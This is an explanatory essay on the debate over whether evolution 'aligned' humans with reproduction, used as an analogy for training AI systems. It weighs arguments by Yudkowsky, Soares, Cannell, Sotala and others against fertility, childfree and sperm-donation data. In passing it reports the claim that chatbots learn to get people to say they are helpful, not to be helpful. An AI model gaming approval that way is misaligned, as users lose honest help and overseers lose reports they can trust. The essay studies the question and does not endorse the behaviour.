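# Humans still want children: the argument that evolution partly succeeded at alignment

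## The argument from evolution and the reply that people still want children

Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, but humans invented contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this as a warning that training an AI system for a goal may not produce a system that pursues that goal. Several other writers reply that most people still want children and love the ones they have, and that the human population has grown to more than eight billion. They conclude that selection for reproduction at least partly worked.

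### Selection, fitness and proxies

Natural selection is the undirected process by which inherited traits become more or less common because their carriers leave more or fewer descendants. Survival matters only if it leads to reproduction. A gene variant that let its carriers live to a hundred but left them sterile would die with them. Within a species, selection changes relative gene frequency, the share of the population that carries a given variant.

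Relatives complicate the counting because they carry many of the same variants. A child gets half of its genes from each parent, and an aunt shares on average a quarter of hers with a niece. Inclusive fitness measures how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and through help to kin. Suppose a woman has two children, and her help lets her sister raise three more than the sister could have raised alone. Each extra niece or nephew counts as half a child, so the three add one and a half, and the woman's total is three and a half. Even if she had one fewer child of her own because she was helping her sister, selection would still favour helping, since one and a half is more than one. Writers on the internet forums where most of this dispute takes place call the measure "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF.

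The woman need not know any of this arithmetic. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out in *The philosophy of social evolution* that altruism in everyday speech means acting from concern for others, while biologists define it by the behaviour's effect on reproduction, whatever the motive. They could therefore classify a mother's behaviour the same way whether she loves her child or calculates gene copies.

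The motives that selection produces are mostly proxies, meaning desires for things that went along with fitness in the environment where the desires evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, and over time the instinct became a compulsion. A squirrel could in principle hoard as part of a plan to have offspring in the spring, but it would need a brain that understands winter, food, mating and how they are linked, and its ancestors had to survive winter long before any such brain existed. Yudkowsky and Soares explain taste the same way. Mutations could connect an existing reward system to sweetness far more easily than to a concept like "nutrition". In the ancestral environment, the conditions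 before farming and modern technology under which human drives evolved, sweet food was usually good food, but in a supermarket it often isn't.

In this debate, alignment means the match between what a process selects or trains for and what the resulting agent pursues. AI researchers call a mismatch inner misalignment. It differs from the more familiar mistake of training for the wrong goal. A developer could choose the right goal and still get a system that pursues a different one, because pursuing the different goal produced the same good scores during training.

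### The argument in steps

In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why humans have any motive besides inclusive fitness, given that their brains can trace how an action affects reproduction. He answered that the concept of natural selection first entered a human brain less than two hundred years ago, so ancestral brains had no such concept for selection to attach a desire to.

The argument took on its present role in 2022, through Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, and Soares's post on what he called the sharp left turn. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

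1. Natural selection shaped humans for a single thing, inclusive fitness, over a very long run of generations.
2. Humans nevertheless do not pursue inclusive fitness. They pursue proxies for it, and when technology separated a proxy from fitness they kept to the proxy.
3. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's internal numbers in small steps that reduce a measured error. Like natural selection, it keeps whatever machinery scores well, regardless of what that machinery aims at.
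4. So training an AI for a goal, however hard and however exactly, gives no assurance that the AI will pursue the goal once its abilities or its surroundings change.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize different parts of the argument. Yudkowsky stresses how simple and exact evolution's criterion was. He argues that if so much selection on such a plain measure did not produce creatures that aim at it, a precise training score will not be enough either. Soares stresses the moment of change. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and they cannot reason about genes. Humans can, but on Soares's account they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. He predicts a similar moment for AI, which he calls the sharp left turn, when its abilities extend to new situations but its alignment does not.

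Ice cream and contraception are the stock examples, and contraception is the stronger one. Someone who eats too much ice cream has a drive that misfires in a world full of sugar, and may well regret it. Someone who uses contraception usually understands how sex leads to children and deliberately chooses not to reproduce, at least on that occasion. Replies to the argument therefore tend to focus on contraception.

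### What Yudkowsky and Soares answer about children

The argument is central to the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" in the 2025 book, and the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 4* extend it. The current version relies less on a single dramatic turn and more on the number of different motives that can produce the same behaviour. In the supplement page *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth movements of its arm, approving looks from the owner, or bright colours. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, and they would lead to different behaviour only later, when the AI has other options. Elsewhere in the supplement, they say that present chatbots learned from data that fit "be helpful" and "get the human to say you are being helpful" equally well, and have tended to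 learn the latter.

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the same page that most humans did not end up with a drive to have as many children as possible. As evidence, they point to sperm and egg banks, which gave people a chance at hundreds of offspring. The public mostly ignored them, while applicants fight for places at Ivy League universities and fans line up around the block for a video game. In a note, they grant the critics' point that plenty of people want a couple of children and some want many, but they add that "caring about having children isn't quite the same thing as caring about genetic fitness".

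To separate the two, they ran an online poll. In it, a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to have a million children born next year each carry one of your chromosomes. Their parents agree to this, and none of the children will know you. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, about 51 percent accepted and 49 percent refused. At $10,000, a small part of what it costs to raise one child, acceptance fell to 30 percent. In a similar poll about simply having a thousand children one would never know, 57 percent said yes. The supplement values the million-chromosome deal at 21,739 ordinary children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. This looks like a mistake, because a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent. People who refused the deal were therefore turning down the equivalent of about 43,500 children, twice the supplement's figure.

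Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers not to take the polls too seriously. Some people may have refused because they distrusted the superbeing, some may have accepted because they believed their genes would make other people's children healthier, and Yudkowsky's Twitter followers don't represent humanity as a whole. Still, the question isolates the desire to pass on one's genes, because it removes almost everything people say they want from having children, such as knowing them and bringing them up. About half of the respondents would not pay a dollar just to pass on their genes, but about half would, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are simply indifferent to them.

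Soares had drawn the same distinction, between loving one's children and copying one's genes, more personally in an earlier essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He wrote that parents would probably go on loving their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes. He expects the two to diverge further as human life becomes less like life on the savanna.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about care for kin. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, they imagine aliens with precise kinship instincts, who sense that one individual shares 50 percent of their ancestry and another only 12.5 percent. Humans have nothing so exact. In them, friendship, romantic love and family love blurred together into a general goodwill that can extend to a stranger. Yudkowsky and Soares see the devotion of parents and the loyalty of siblings, which a defender of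 evolution's record would point to, as one more loose proxy, though they are very glad to have it.

### Who says that evolution succeeded

In its simplest form, the reply disputes premise 2 by arguing that people want children themselves, not just sex. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who have condoms stop using them in order to conceive. They accept pregnancy, childbirth and years of expense, and some go through IVF, which gets them a child without any of the pleasure that was supposed to be the proxy. The post concludes that "we are somehow pretty well aligned" with evolution, and offers two guesses as to why. Lineages that cared only for sex may have died out once they learned to avoid pregnancy. The human reward system may also have a ceiling, so that sixteen descendants feel no better than three.

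The post also claims that humans are remarkably nice: they adopt, give money for malaria nets, and protect tigers. But money spent on strangers' children does little for the donor's own genes, as the writer partly admits, so the evidence for human kindness is to some degree evidence against alignment with fitness.

The strongest reply came from a commenter under the post, who thought condoms were too weak an example and proposed sperm donation instead. Most men have one or two children, but a donor can have hundreds with little more effort than some travel, an increase in fitness of more than 10,000 percent. The commenter compared this with the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which gave carriers an advantage of about 5 percent and is one of the strongest known cases of recent selection in humans. Nearly all men pass up the much larger gain from donating. This is strong evidence against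 the claim that humans pursue fitness in general, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that selection left people with a robust desire for a family, since a man who wants to raise two children has no particular reason to want hundreds he will never meet.

Jacob Cannell, who writes often on LessWrong about brains and AI, has defended a bolder version. In a 2022 reply to Soares's passage about condoms, he maintained that humans do optimise for fitness in their heads, partly by habit and partly by explicit planning. He pointed to nobles of past centuries who schemed for their bloodlines, and noted that preventing an unwanted birth can serve a person's fitness in the long run. His October 2023 post, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, uses the nobles again but now rests his case on the enormous number of humans. It grants that evolution did not make humans consciously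 pursue fitness and nothing else, which he says would probably be a bad design anyway. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an exchange from the same month, suggests that Cannell may mostly accept what his opponents say about individual people. If so, they disagree about whether the question should concern individuals or humanity as a whole.

Kaj Sotala, another long-standing contributor to the forum, objects to earlier steps in the argument. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he calls premise 1 a technically incorrect shorthand and premise 2 at least misleading, because selection acts on particular traits, which can include a desire for children. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, finds humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection", but she first argues that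 selection, in the broadest sense, favours existence, with genes as one means to it.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, does not make this reply, though he is often grouped with those who do. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he accepts that humans diverged from fitness and attributes this to features peculiar to evolution. Later that year he and Nora Belrose published "AI is easy to control", which argues that instilling human values in an AI will be easy. A critical response, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, quotes their sentence "Crucially, this doesn't mean humans are 'aligned to evolution'". To the critic's knowledge, Soares would not call humans aligned with evolution either. Pope and Soares therefore agree on premise 2. Pope disputes premise 3, that natural selection resembles the training of an AI. When Soares published his own *Quick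 takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Pope wrote in his answer that "Evolution analogies are bad."

Someone could agree with Cannell about the size of the species, Soares about individuals, and Pope about machines. Three questions therefore need separate answers. What do people want when they want children, and did natural selection produce that desire? What would count as success for a process like evolution: a large species, the spread of particular genes, or individuals who aim at fitness? And how much of the answer carries over to an AI trained by gradient descent?

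## How strongly people want children, and whether evolution selected for it

Kaj Sotala thinks that selection favoured the desire for children, much as it favoured the desire for sex, and that both desires have survived into the modern world. He begins by arguing that selection never aimed at fitness.

### Moths, breeders and birds

Sotala imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Colour depends on a single gene with a light and a dark variant, and every moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder mates all the moths with two light copies, three-quarters of the mixed moths and half of the moths with two dark copies, since some of these look light enough. If each mated moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark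 ones. Dividing each variant's new number of copies by its old number gives its fitness, which is 45 for light and 32.5 for dark.

These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths. A breeder who preferred dark moths would have given the dark variant the higher number, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to increase fitness. Sotala argues that the equations stay the same when birds do the selecting. In England's industrial cities, soot made dark moths harder for birds to spot, so dark moths spread. When the air cleared, selection favoured light moths instead, and they came back. On this view, we should ask whether humans still have the particular traits that selection favoured, such as care for their young, rather than whether they pursue fitness.

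Leo Gao, an AI researcher who replied under the essay, accepted the arithmetic but denied that the breeder and the birds are equivalent. The breeder chooses a colour, and then moths of that colour reproduce. In the wild nobody chooses, and dark moths spread in a sooty city because they survive and reproduce better there. The favoured colour changes back and forth, but differences in reproduction always determine which colour spreads, so reproduction is the better description of what natural selection favours. Gao has the stronger case here, but he said the distinction matters little because he agreed with Sotala that humans still have roughly the drives they evolved with.

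### Small families before contraception

Sotala lists three of those drives: people want to have sex, to have children, and to protect children, including other people's. Robert Wright gives a shorter list in *The Moral Animal*, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib in 2010. Wright argues that selection didn't need to instil an overwhelming conscious desire for children, because it could make people love sex and then love the babies who arrived nine months later. That arrangement worked until contraception let people have sex without having babies.

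Sotala answers that people could always avoid raising children. A newborn needs years of care, so parents who did not want one could let it die. His evidence comes from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different cultures treat the young. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, and they generally have fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Sotala concludes that evolution gave people a way of weighing children against other goods, which leads to small families in a forager's circumstances and large ones in a farmer's. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that modern wealth is returning people to forager habits. If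 so, contraception mostly helped people limit the size of their families, as they had done before farming.

A commenter objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the dangers and physical strain of pregnancy. Sotala agreed that the two are not equivalent. The comparison with foragers is also limited. Foragers had smaller families than farmers, but couples in any forager population that lasted must have averaged at least two children who grew up and had children of their own. Where many children died young, that took far more than two births.

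Infanticide also shows that parents needed some motive to keep a baby alive once they had it. This supports one of Sotala's drives, but Wright's account already includes that motive. Infanticide does not show that selection favoured another of Sotala's drives, a wish for children before conception.

Caplan offers better evidence for a wish for children. He says that most women and even a majority of men admit to some "baby fever", and that people praised huge numbers of descendants long before Darwin. In Genesis, God promises to multiply Abraham's seed "as the stars of the heaven". One of Caplan's readers asked why, in that case, so many people use contraception when they can get it. Another argued that if baby fever is partly heritable, the people who have it will make up more of each new generation. This second point counts against Sotala with regard to the past, because before reliable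 contraception, a couple with a strong sex drive and only a faint wish for children would usually have had children anyway. Selection therefore had less opportunity to strengthen the wish, though it may be doing so faster now.

### What people say they want, and how many they have

When Gao raised falling birth rates, Sotala replied that they seemed less relevant to him than the fact that most people still want children. The desire for children needs to be measured separately from births, because people have children they did not plan and fail to have children they hoped for.

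For its 2025 report, the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) had the polling firm YouGov ask 14,000 people in 14 countries about both. Nater (2025), in *The “real fertility crisis”?*, sets out the detailed results for Population Connection, an advocacy group worried about population growth. Two children was the most common ideal in every country. Only 7 percent of men and 8 percent of women wanted none, and about a tenth wanted four or more. Counting "four or more" as four, and leaving out people who named no number, the ideals average about 2.1 children. The survey also compared people's ideals with what they expected or already had:

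| Compared with their ideal number | Adults of reproductive age expect | Adults aged 50 and over had |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 37% | 38% |
| Fewer | 11% | 31% |
| More | 7% | 12% |
| Did not know or would not say | 45% | 19% |

Among people who have probably finished having children, those who had fewer than they wanted outnumber those who had more by over two to one. UNFPA (2025) attributed this to "lack of choice, not desire", and more than half of its respondents named economic obstacles. A larger UNFPA survey, *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams* (2026), covered more than 108,000 adults under 40 in 73 countries and territories. UNFPA similarly concluded that fertility is falling because of money and housing, not because people reject family life.

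Births show how much people will give up for these ideals. In South Korea, about 40 percent of adults want two children, but women have 0.8 on average. In Nigeria, women have 4.3 on average, though more of them want two than want four or more. A birth rate can therefore understate or overstate the desire for children. Almost a third of UNFPA's respondents said they or a partner had had an unintended pregnancy.

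Global fertility has fallen from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). US fertility has fallen to a record low of 1.6, according to Chamie's *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026). The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick go further than the UN. In an abstract that Marginal Revolution posted as *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself (about 2.1 births per woman where few children die). They expect world population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

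Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also found that most of the fall in fertility has come outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. This fits badly with Hanson's idea that growing rich turns people back into foragers. It is also hard to take "we can't afford it" literally, because women had about one more child each on average in 1990, when the world was poorer. People who say they can't afford a second child usually mean that they can't have one and also the housing, schooling and free time they think a family should have. That constraint is real, but it also reflects how much they want a second child compared with those other things.

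### People who want no children

Sotala cited a 2022 study in which 22 percent of people neither had nor wanted children, and took the other 78 percent to be people who had or wanted them. The 22 percent figure matches Neal and Neal (2022), *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults*, a survey of 1,500 adults in Michigan. Neal and Neal classed 21.6 percent as childfree, meaning that they had no children, planned none and did not wish they had any. But the rest include 9.9 percent who were undecided about having children and 3.6 percent who planned none and did not know whether they wished they had any. That leaves about 65 percent who had children, planned to have them or wished they had them. Some of the parents may not have wanted children either, since respondents were asked only whether they had any, including stepchildren.

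The same researchers got a similar estimate when they repeated the Michigan survey (Neal and Neal, 2023), but Michigan is not typical of the country. *The spatial distribution of the U.S. childfree population* (Neal and Neal, 2026) compared all fifty states and found that Michigan had the second-highest share, 19.9 percent, after California. Louisiana's share was 9.4 percent. Childfree people are much rarer in poorer countries. *Prevalence and predictors of childfree people in developing countries* (Neal and Neal, 2025) found that, on average across 46 of these countries, 3.3 percent of single women aged 15 to 29 had no children and wanted none. Among women who had ever married, the share was below 1 percent in all 51 countries with data.

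How the desire for children has changed over time matters more for Sotala's argument than its exact level. Among Americans of childbearing age without children, the share who want none rose from 13.8 percent in 2002 to 29.4 percent in 2023. Genes cannot have changed that much in two decades, so people with the same inherited drives came to different conclusions, and their stated wishes changed along with their behaviour. Sotala can explain this, because he expects people to weigh children differently in different circumstances. But if the same evolved way of weighing things can lead a growing number of people to want no children, it does not guarantee that people will go on wanting them.

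### Relatives and later descendants

People's care for kin follows genetic relatedness more closely than the general goodwill that Yudkowsky and Soares describe might suggest. Elainie Madsen and colleagues tested this in "Kinship and altruism" (2007). Volunteers in Britain and South Africa held a painful sitting position against a wall, without a chair, and the longer they held it, the larger the reward a particular relative received. They generally endured more for closer relatives. The researchers ruled out sexual attraction, generational differences and the hope of a returned favour as explanations. But effort did not rise in exact proportion to relatedness, so the result fits a rough evolved preference for close kin better than a precise calculation of shared genes.

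Parents with a drive to leave descendants might still have small families if they were trading quantity for quality. One of Caplan's readers argued that humans specialise in a few very valuable children, and that a successful child now takes more investment than ever. If so, two well-educated children might leave more grandchildren than five neglected ones.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in 2012 with records of some 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. People who had fewer children had descendants who did better in schooling and income, especially if the family was already well off. But those descendants did not have more children themselves, so the smaller families still ended up with fewer descendants. Results from one Swedish cohort may not hold elsewhere or over many more generations, but they count against the claim that modern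 couples have small families because small families leave more descendants in the end.

### Sperm donors

Sperm donation lets men pass on their genes without raising children, so it tests whether they will go out of their way for the genes alone. Few men could become donors, a fact missing from the forum version of the argument, in which nearly all men pass up an enormous gain in fitness. *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an essay that collects research and press reports, cites the sociologist Rene Almeling's finding that American sperm banks reject more than 90 percent of applicants, many for low sperm counts. In 2001 the California Cryobank accepted only 3 to 5 percent and required donors to be at least five feet nine inches tall and to have been to college. Successful applicants typically donate every week for six months to a year and give up sex for two days before each visit.

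Even so, applying would make sense for anyone who mainly wanted to spread his genes. Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank, estimates that its average donor fathers 25 children. If a man has a 4 percent chance of acceptance, each application would therefore produce about one child on average. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different banks and years, but filling out some forms and taking blood tests is very little effort for one child. (The average would fall if every man applied, because only so many women want donor sperm.) A man who cared mainly about his genes would gladly pay for the chance. In reality the banks pay donors, at $50 to $75 a visit in Almeling's research, and offer finder's fees because suitable men are scarce.

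A few men have reportedly fathered more than a hundred children each. Ed Houben, who donates privately and so doesn't need a sperm bank's approval, estimated in 2015 that he had about 136 children, and an Englishman claimed 800 by January 2016. Bertold Wiesner may have fathered 300 to 600 children by using his own sperm to treat other men's wives at his British fertility clinic. Human motives can evidently produce this behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether such men want descendants or something else, such as sex, gratitude or admiration.

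Sotala answers that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection could not have favoured a desire to use them. This is a fair explanation of why men ignore them. But in giving it, Sotala also concedes that selection gave men particular desires, perhaps including a desire for a family, but no general aim of passing on their genes that they would apply to new opportunities.

### Old drives with new effects

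Gao made the same concession in his main reply to Sotala. He wrote that nobody claims humans suddenly acquired a new drive to make art that replaced their drive to have children. The old drives are still there, but while they reliably led to surviving children in the ancestral environment, they now lead to fewer and fewer, even though people still want children.

Sotala responded by distinguishing two arguments that he thought people often confuse. The weak argument is that a behaviour can outlast the conditions that made it useful, so the process that produced it doesn't guarantee what its later effects will be. He accepted this for both humans and AI. The strong argument is that humans now act in ways completely disconnected from what they were selected for, so we should expect a trained AI to depart from its goal beyond recognition. He rejected this because most people still want children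 and go to great trouble to have them.

The fertility figures support him on the strong argument and Gao on the weak one. People have not abandoned reproduction, since two children is the most common ideal. But people who want two children often have only one, and in much of the world people with the same drives as their ancestors are having too few children to maintain the population.

Gao was not satisfied, because he thinks the weak argument is the only one needed. He argued that some drives, such as the drive to breathe, more or less fix the behaviour. Others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do, and then behaviour can change suddenly. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. When people learned how, the same motives led them to build vaccine factories and run international health campaigns, and smallpox disappeared.

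Sotala granted that the behaviour was new but said that people of any period would have understood it. If they heard about magicians who destroyed a disease for ever, they might wonder why the magicians bothered to save other tribes, but they would easily understand wanting to destroy the disease. He made a similar argument about a tribal warrior who despises office life. The warrior fights to gain love, respect and power, and he might despise modern society less if he learned that it offers other ways to gain them.

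## What would count as success: the size of the species, the spread of genes, or what individuals aim at

Sotala and Gao agree on most of the facts about what people want but disagree about whether evolution succeeded. The answer depends on how success is measured. Humanity does extremely well by population size and badly by what individuals aim at, while the spread of gene variants can't measure the success of a whole species.

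### The size of the species

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges evolution's success by the size of the species. He argues that people who fear misaligned AI mostly fear extinction, so the matching failure for evolution would be a species that became "too intelligent to reproduce" and died out. Humans have done the opposite, and he scores them more than ten thousand times higher than a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence regularly turned species against reproduction, archaeologists should have found traces of some that went extinct that way, such as clever dinosaurs or elephants that built cities, but they have found none.

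CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a status report for the treaty on trade in endangered species, gives estimates that add up to about 362,000 western gorillas, 330,000 to 460,000 chimpanzees and fewer than 5,000 eastern gorillas. Eight billion people outnumber the western gorillas by about 22,000 to one and the eastern gorillas by about 1.7 million to one, so Cannell's figure holds even for the most common African apes. But humans have also reduced the number of apes. Every African ape except the mountain gorilla is in decline, largely because of poaching, disease and the loss of forest, and Grauer's gorilla fell from an estimated 16,900 in 1995 to 3,800 in 2015. Even if western gorillas were once ten times as common, today's human population would still outnumber that earlier population by about 2,000 to one.

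The numbers don't show why the species grew. A commenter under Cannell's post proposed total body mass as the measure of success, and cattle scored higher than humans. Cattle score that high because people like beef and milk, so the score isn't evidence of what cattle want.

Cannell thinks such questions miss the point. He compares Soares's complaint about condoms to a naive engineer's criticism of one detail of a design that ignores how well the whole design performs. On his account, evolution gave humans many overlapping safeguards, and each can fail in most individuals without harming the species. If the other safeguards started failing too often, people who consciously want many descendants would become more common.

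Cannell also sets a low standard for success. He would count a future with a few million people, in living bodies or in detailed simulations, as a partial success. One commenter guessed that the future would hold about 1 percent of what evolution could in principle have got out of humanity, and called that failure. Cannell replied that nobody says a person with $100 billion has failed at getting rich because a fortune of $100 trillion is conceivable.

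Cannell's premise about the missing ruins is his weakest. He admits that people could not have found themselves in a species that had already died out, so human survival proves little by itself, and he turns to other species for evidence. But if humans are the only species on Earth to have reached cities and contraception, there would be no ruins whether nine in ten intelligent species stop reproducing or only one in ten. The empty record therefore favours Cannell only if we have a separate reason to think that other species reached this stage. A commenter listed three possibilities: intelligent species rarely turn against reproduction, intelligence itself is rare, or intelligent species usually leave biology behind, so that the first to do it on a planet is also the last. The commenter favoured a mixture of the last two, which the fossil record does not rule out.

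Timing is also a problem. A species whose members preferred other things to children would score highest just before its population shrank as a result. With fertility near or below replacement, humanity could be at that point now. Cannell says in a footnote that humans are on track to become the most successful species ever "if current trends continue", but adds that this is another story.

### The spread of genes

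The LessWrong user TekhneMakre rejected Cannell's measure because selection favours genes that gain share, whether or not the species grows. The two usually happen together, but not always.

A gene can become more common while the population shrinks. For example, a population of 1,000 might include 100 carriers of a gene that, for simplicity, passes from a single parent to all its offspring. Carriers would have 1.1 offspring each and the other 900 individuals would have 1.0, but the gene also reduces everyone's offspring by 5 percent, perhaps because carriers foul the water supply. The carriers then have 100 × 1.1 × 0.95 = 104.5 offspring, and the others have 900 × 0.95 = 855. The next generation has 959.5 members, and carriers make up 10.9 percent of it, up from 10 percent.

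In TekhneMakre's version, the harm grows with every copy of the gene. If it grows in proportion to the gene's share, it reaches 50 percent once everybody is a carrier, and each individual then leaves only 0.55 offspring. Selection favours the gene throughout because carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers. A gene that helped everyone but left carriers with fewer offspring than non-carriers would die out, however large the benefit. If carriers leave 0.9 offspring but raise everyone's output by 5 percent, the population grows to 1,039.5 while the gene's share falls to 9.1 percent.

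TekhneMakre granted that selection comes closer to favouring larger numbers while a species still has room to expand, but said this ends once the species fills its niche. Another reader found it absurd to measure success by the spread of genes, because a gene that took over a population would count as fully successful even if it cut that population from a million to ten. Someone replied that evolution is not directed at avoiding extinction. The standard describes which genes spread, whether or not anyone would call the result a success.

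Cannell answered that selection also works on larger units. A gene that spreads by harming its species may eventually destroy the species and itself, so over time selection favours species that have defences against such genes. He pointed to defences against transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) and retroviruses (which insert their genes into it). TekhneMakre did not deny that species compete, but argued that nearly all the selection that built human brains took place between members of the same species.

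TekhneMakre also accused Cannell of choosing the goal after seeing the result. Any search counts as a success if you can pick out its most striking result and declare that to have been the goal. This is a fair criticism of using population size as the measure of success, because the exceptional number of humans doesn't show that selection for number made them.

Cannell maintained that the details didn't matter, because humans are a success by any reasonable measure of evolutionary fitness. Gene frequency is an exception. By that measure, some people and some genes do better than others, but humanity as a whole can neither succeed nor fail. The shares of all the variants of a gene always add up to 100 percent, whether the population is eight thousand or eight billion. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, includes Sotala's reminder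 that average fitness across a species can't change, because fitness is relative. Falling birth rates don't alter this. If educated city dwellers have one child and the Amish have seven, genes common among the Amish gain exactly the share that other variants lose.

### What individuals aim at

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares makes a claim about individuals and supports it with a series of hypothetical offers. Someone proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that serves the same evolutionary purposes, such as getting you to settle somewhere safe with plenty of food, but does so by calculation and with more foresight. If you worry that potential partners will find you dull, the person making the offer will adjust your attractiveness to compensate. Soares would refuse, although someone who cared only about fitness would accept. He asks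 readers who would also refuse to check whether they are doing so for the sake of future nieces and grandchildren or because they want to keep something they love.

Soares also asks parents whether they would protest if their children swapped their genomes for silicon. If genes were the point of having children, the swap would destroy almost everything of value about the children. His most extreme offer is to kill you now and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. For a fitness maximiser, this would be close to the best possible offer. Soares adds that he would gladly be replaced by something that pursued his own considered values, so he objects to the replacement's goal and not simply to being replaced.

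Alex Turner, an AI researcher, objected to the question about genomes. Throughout human evolution, the only way to leave copies of yourself was to leave DNA, so the history of selection fits both "spread your genes" and "spread the patterns that make you up, in whatever material", and is not evidence for one over the other. Parents of silicon children might be departing from what selection favoured or continuing it in a different material.

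Soares had partly anticipated this. He agreed that evolution can't want anything, so there is no fact about whether it "wanted" descendants or genomes, but he didn't find that reassuring. Byrnes makes the same point with an imaginary designer called Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago to have high fitness and returns to find that they have swapped their DNA for a different, cancer-proof molecule. Ev might be pleased or horrified, and readers can choose either reaction because both fit everything Ev did while designing humans. Turner's objection therefore weakens the silicon example but not the other two. A person who refuses to become a gene-spreading machine rejects fitness however it is defined.

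Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that Soares's offers frighten people for the wrong reasons. In an essay now titled *Deprecated*, she replaced the brain surgery with pills. One makes the healthiest food taste delicious, and another gives you an instinctive love of healthy places. She expected most people to take at least one. She also imagined a genie who has found you a partner who is perfect except that they will die if exposed to fine art. She thought most single people would want to meet this partner. Some people already choose partners for their health and parenting, and give up careers that wouldn't fit with a family.

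The pills make the offer more attractive, but they also give people other reasons to accept it. One commenter would take the food pill to lose weight and live longer, and noticed that he had not thought about having more children. Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, looked at the most extreme real cases, the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm. As far as he knew, none of them had spent money to have more offspring, though a doctor with a few million dollars could simply have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies.

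Tekofsky withdrew the essay because she and Soares had been using "optimizer" differently. In everyday speech, a student who studies every waking hour except for one evening a week with a partner is optimizing for grades. In Soares's stricter sense, an optimizer gives no weight to anything except its goal. A commenter suggested a more useful test, which is whether someone who wants something keeps searching, inventively and without limit, for further ways to get much more of it. Hardly anyone searches like this for ways to spread their genes, including people who want large families.

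As evidence, she described her first pregnancy, when she began to feel that she was part of an organism stretching across generations and that her own needs came second to those of her bloodline. The commenter replied that a fitness maximiser would have felt this way before the pregnancy, and about cousins too, at an eighth of the strength. Her experience sounded like a mother beginning to love her child. That love may well have evolved because it helped to spread genes, but spreading genes was not her reason for feeling it.

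### How the dialogue ended

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Cannell thought it unfair to expect explicit calculation from a brain that runs on 20 watts, and noted that in most species many individuals never reproduce. TekhneMakre replied that what matters is whether they would have reproduced more if they had tried, and many modern people obviously would have. Cannell answered that trying is irrelevant, because choosing not to reproduce has the same evolutionary result as dying young.

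TekhneMakre allowed that a few people probably do aim at something like fitness, such as the most prolific sperm donors, women who freely choose to have a dozen children, and perhaps Genghis Khan. TekhneMakre didn't count Cannell's example, Elon Musk, because he could have many more children by donating sperm if he really tried.

TekhneMakre and Cannell then argued about what had caused humanity's growth. TekhneMakre said that people develop technology for all kinds of reasons, and that the power it gives them will increase their numbers for a while whatever they want, so this kind of growth shouldn't count as alignment. Cannell replied that for some 10,000 years human brains have been changing the world to suit their own values, and the world has also become enormously better for human genetic fitness. He concluded that any gap between what brains value and what benefits genetic fitness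 can't have done much damage.

Human brains have reshaped the world to suit people, and the fitness of cattle has become enormous too, but nobody would conclude from this that people care about cattle genes. The interests of people and cattle genes overlap because people want beef and milk. If people found something they liked better, they would keep far fewer cows. Cannell could accept this, since he claims only that the gap has done little harm so far. But success that depends on overlapping interests gives little assurance about what happens when the overlap ends.

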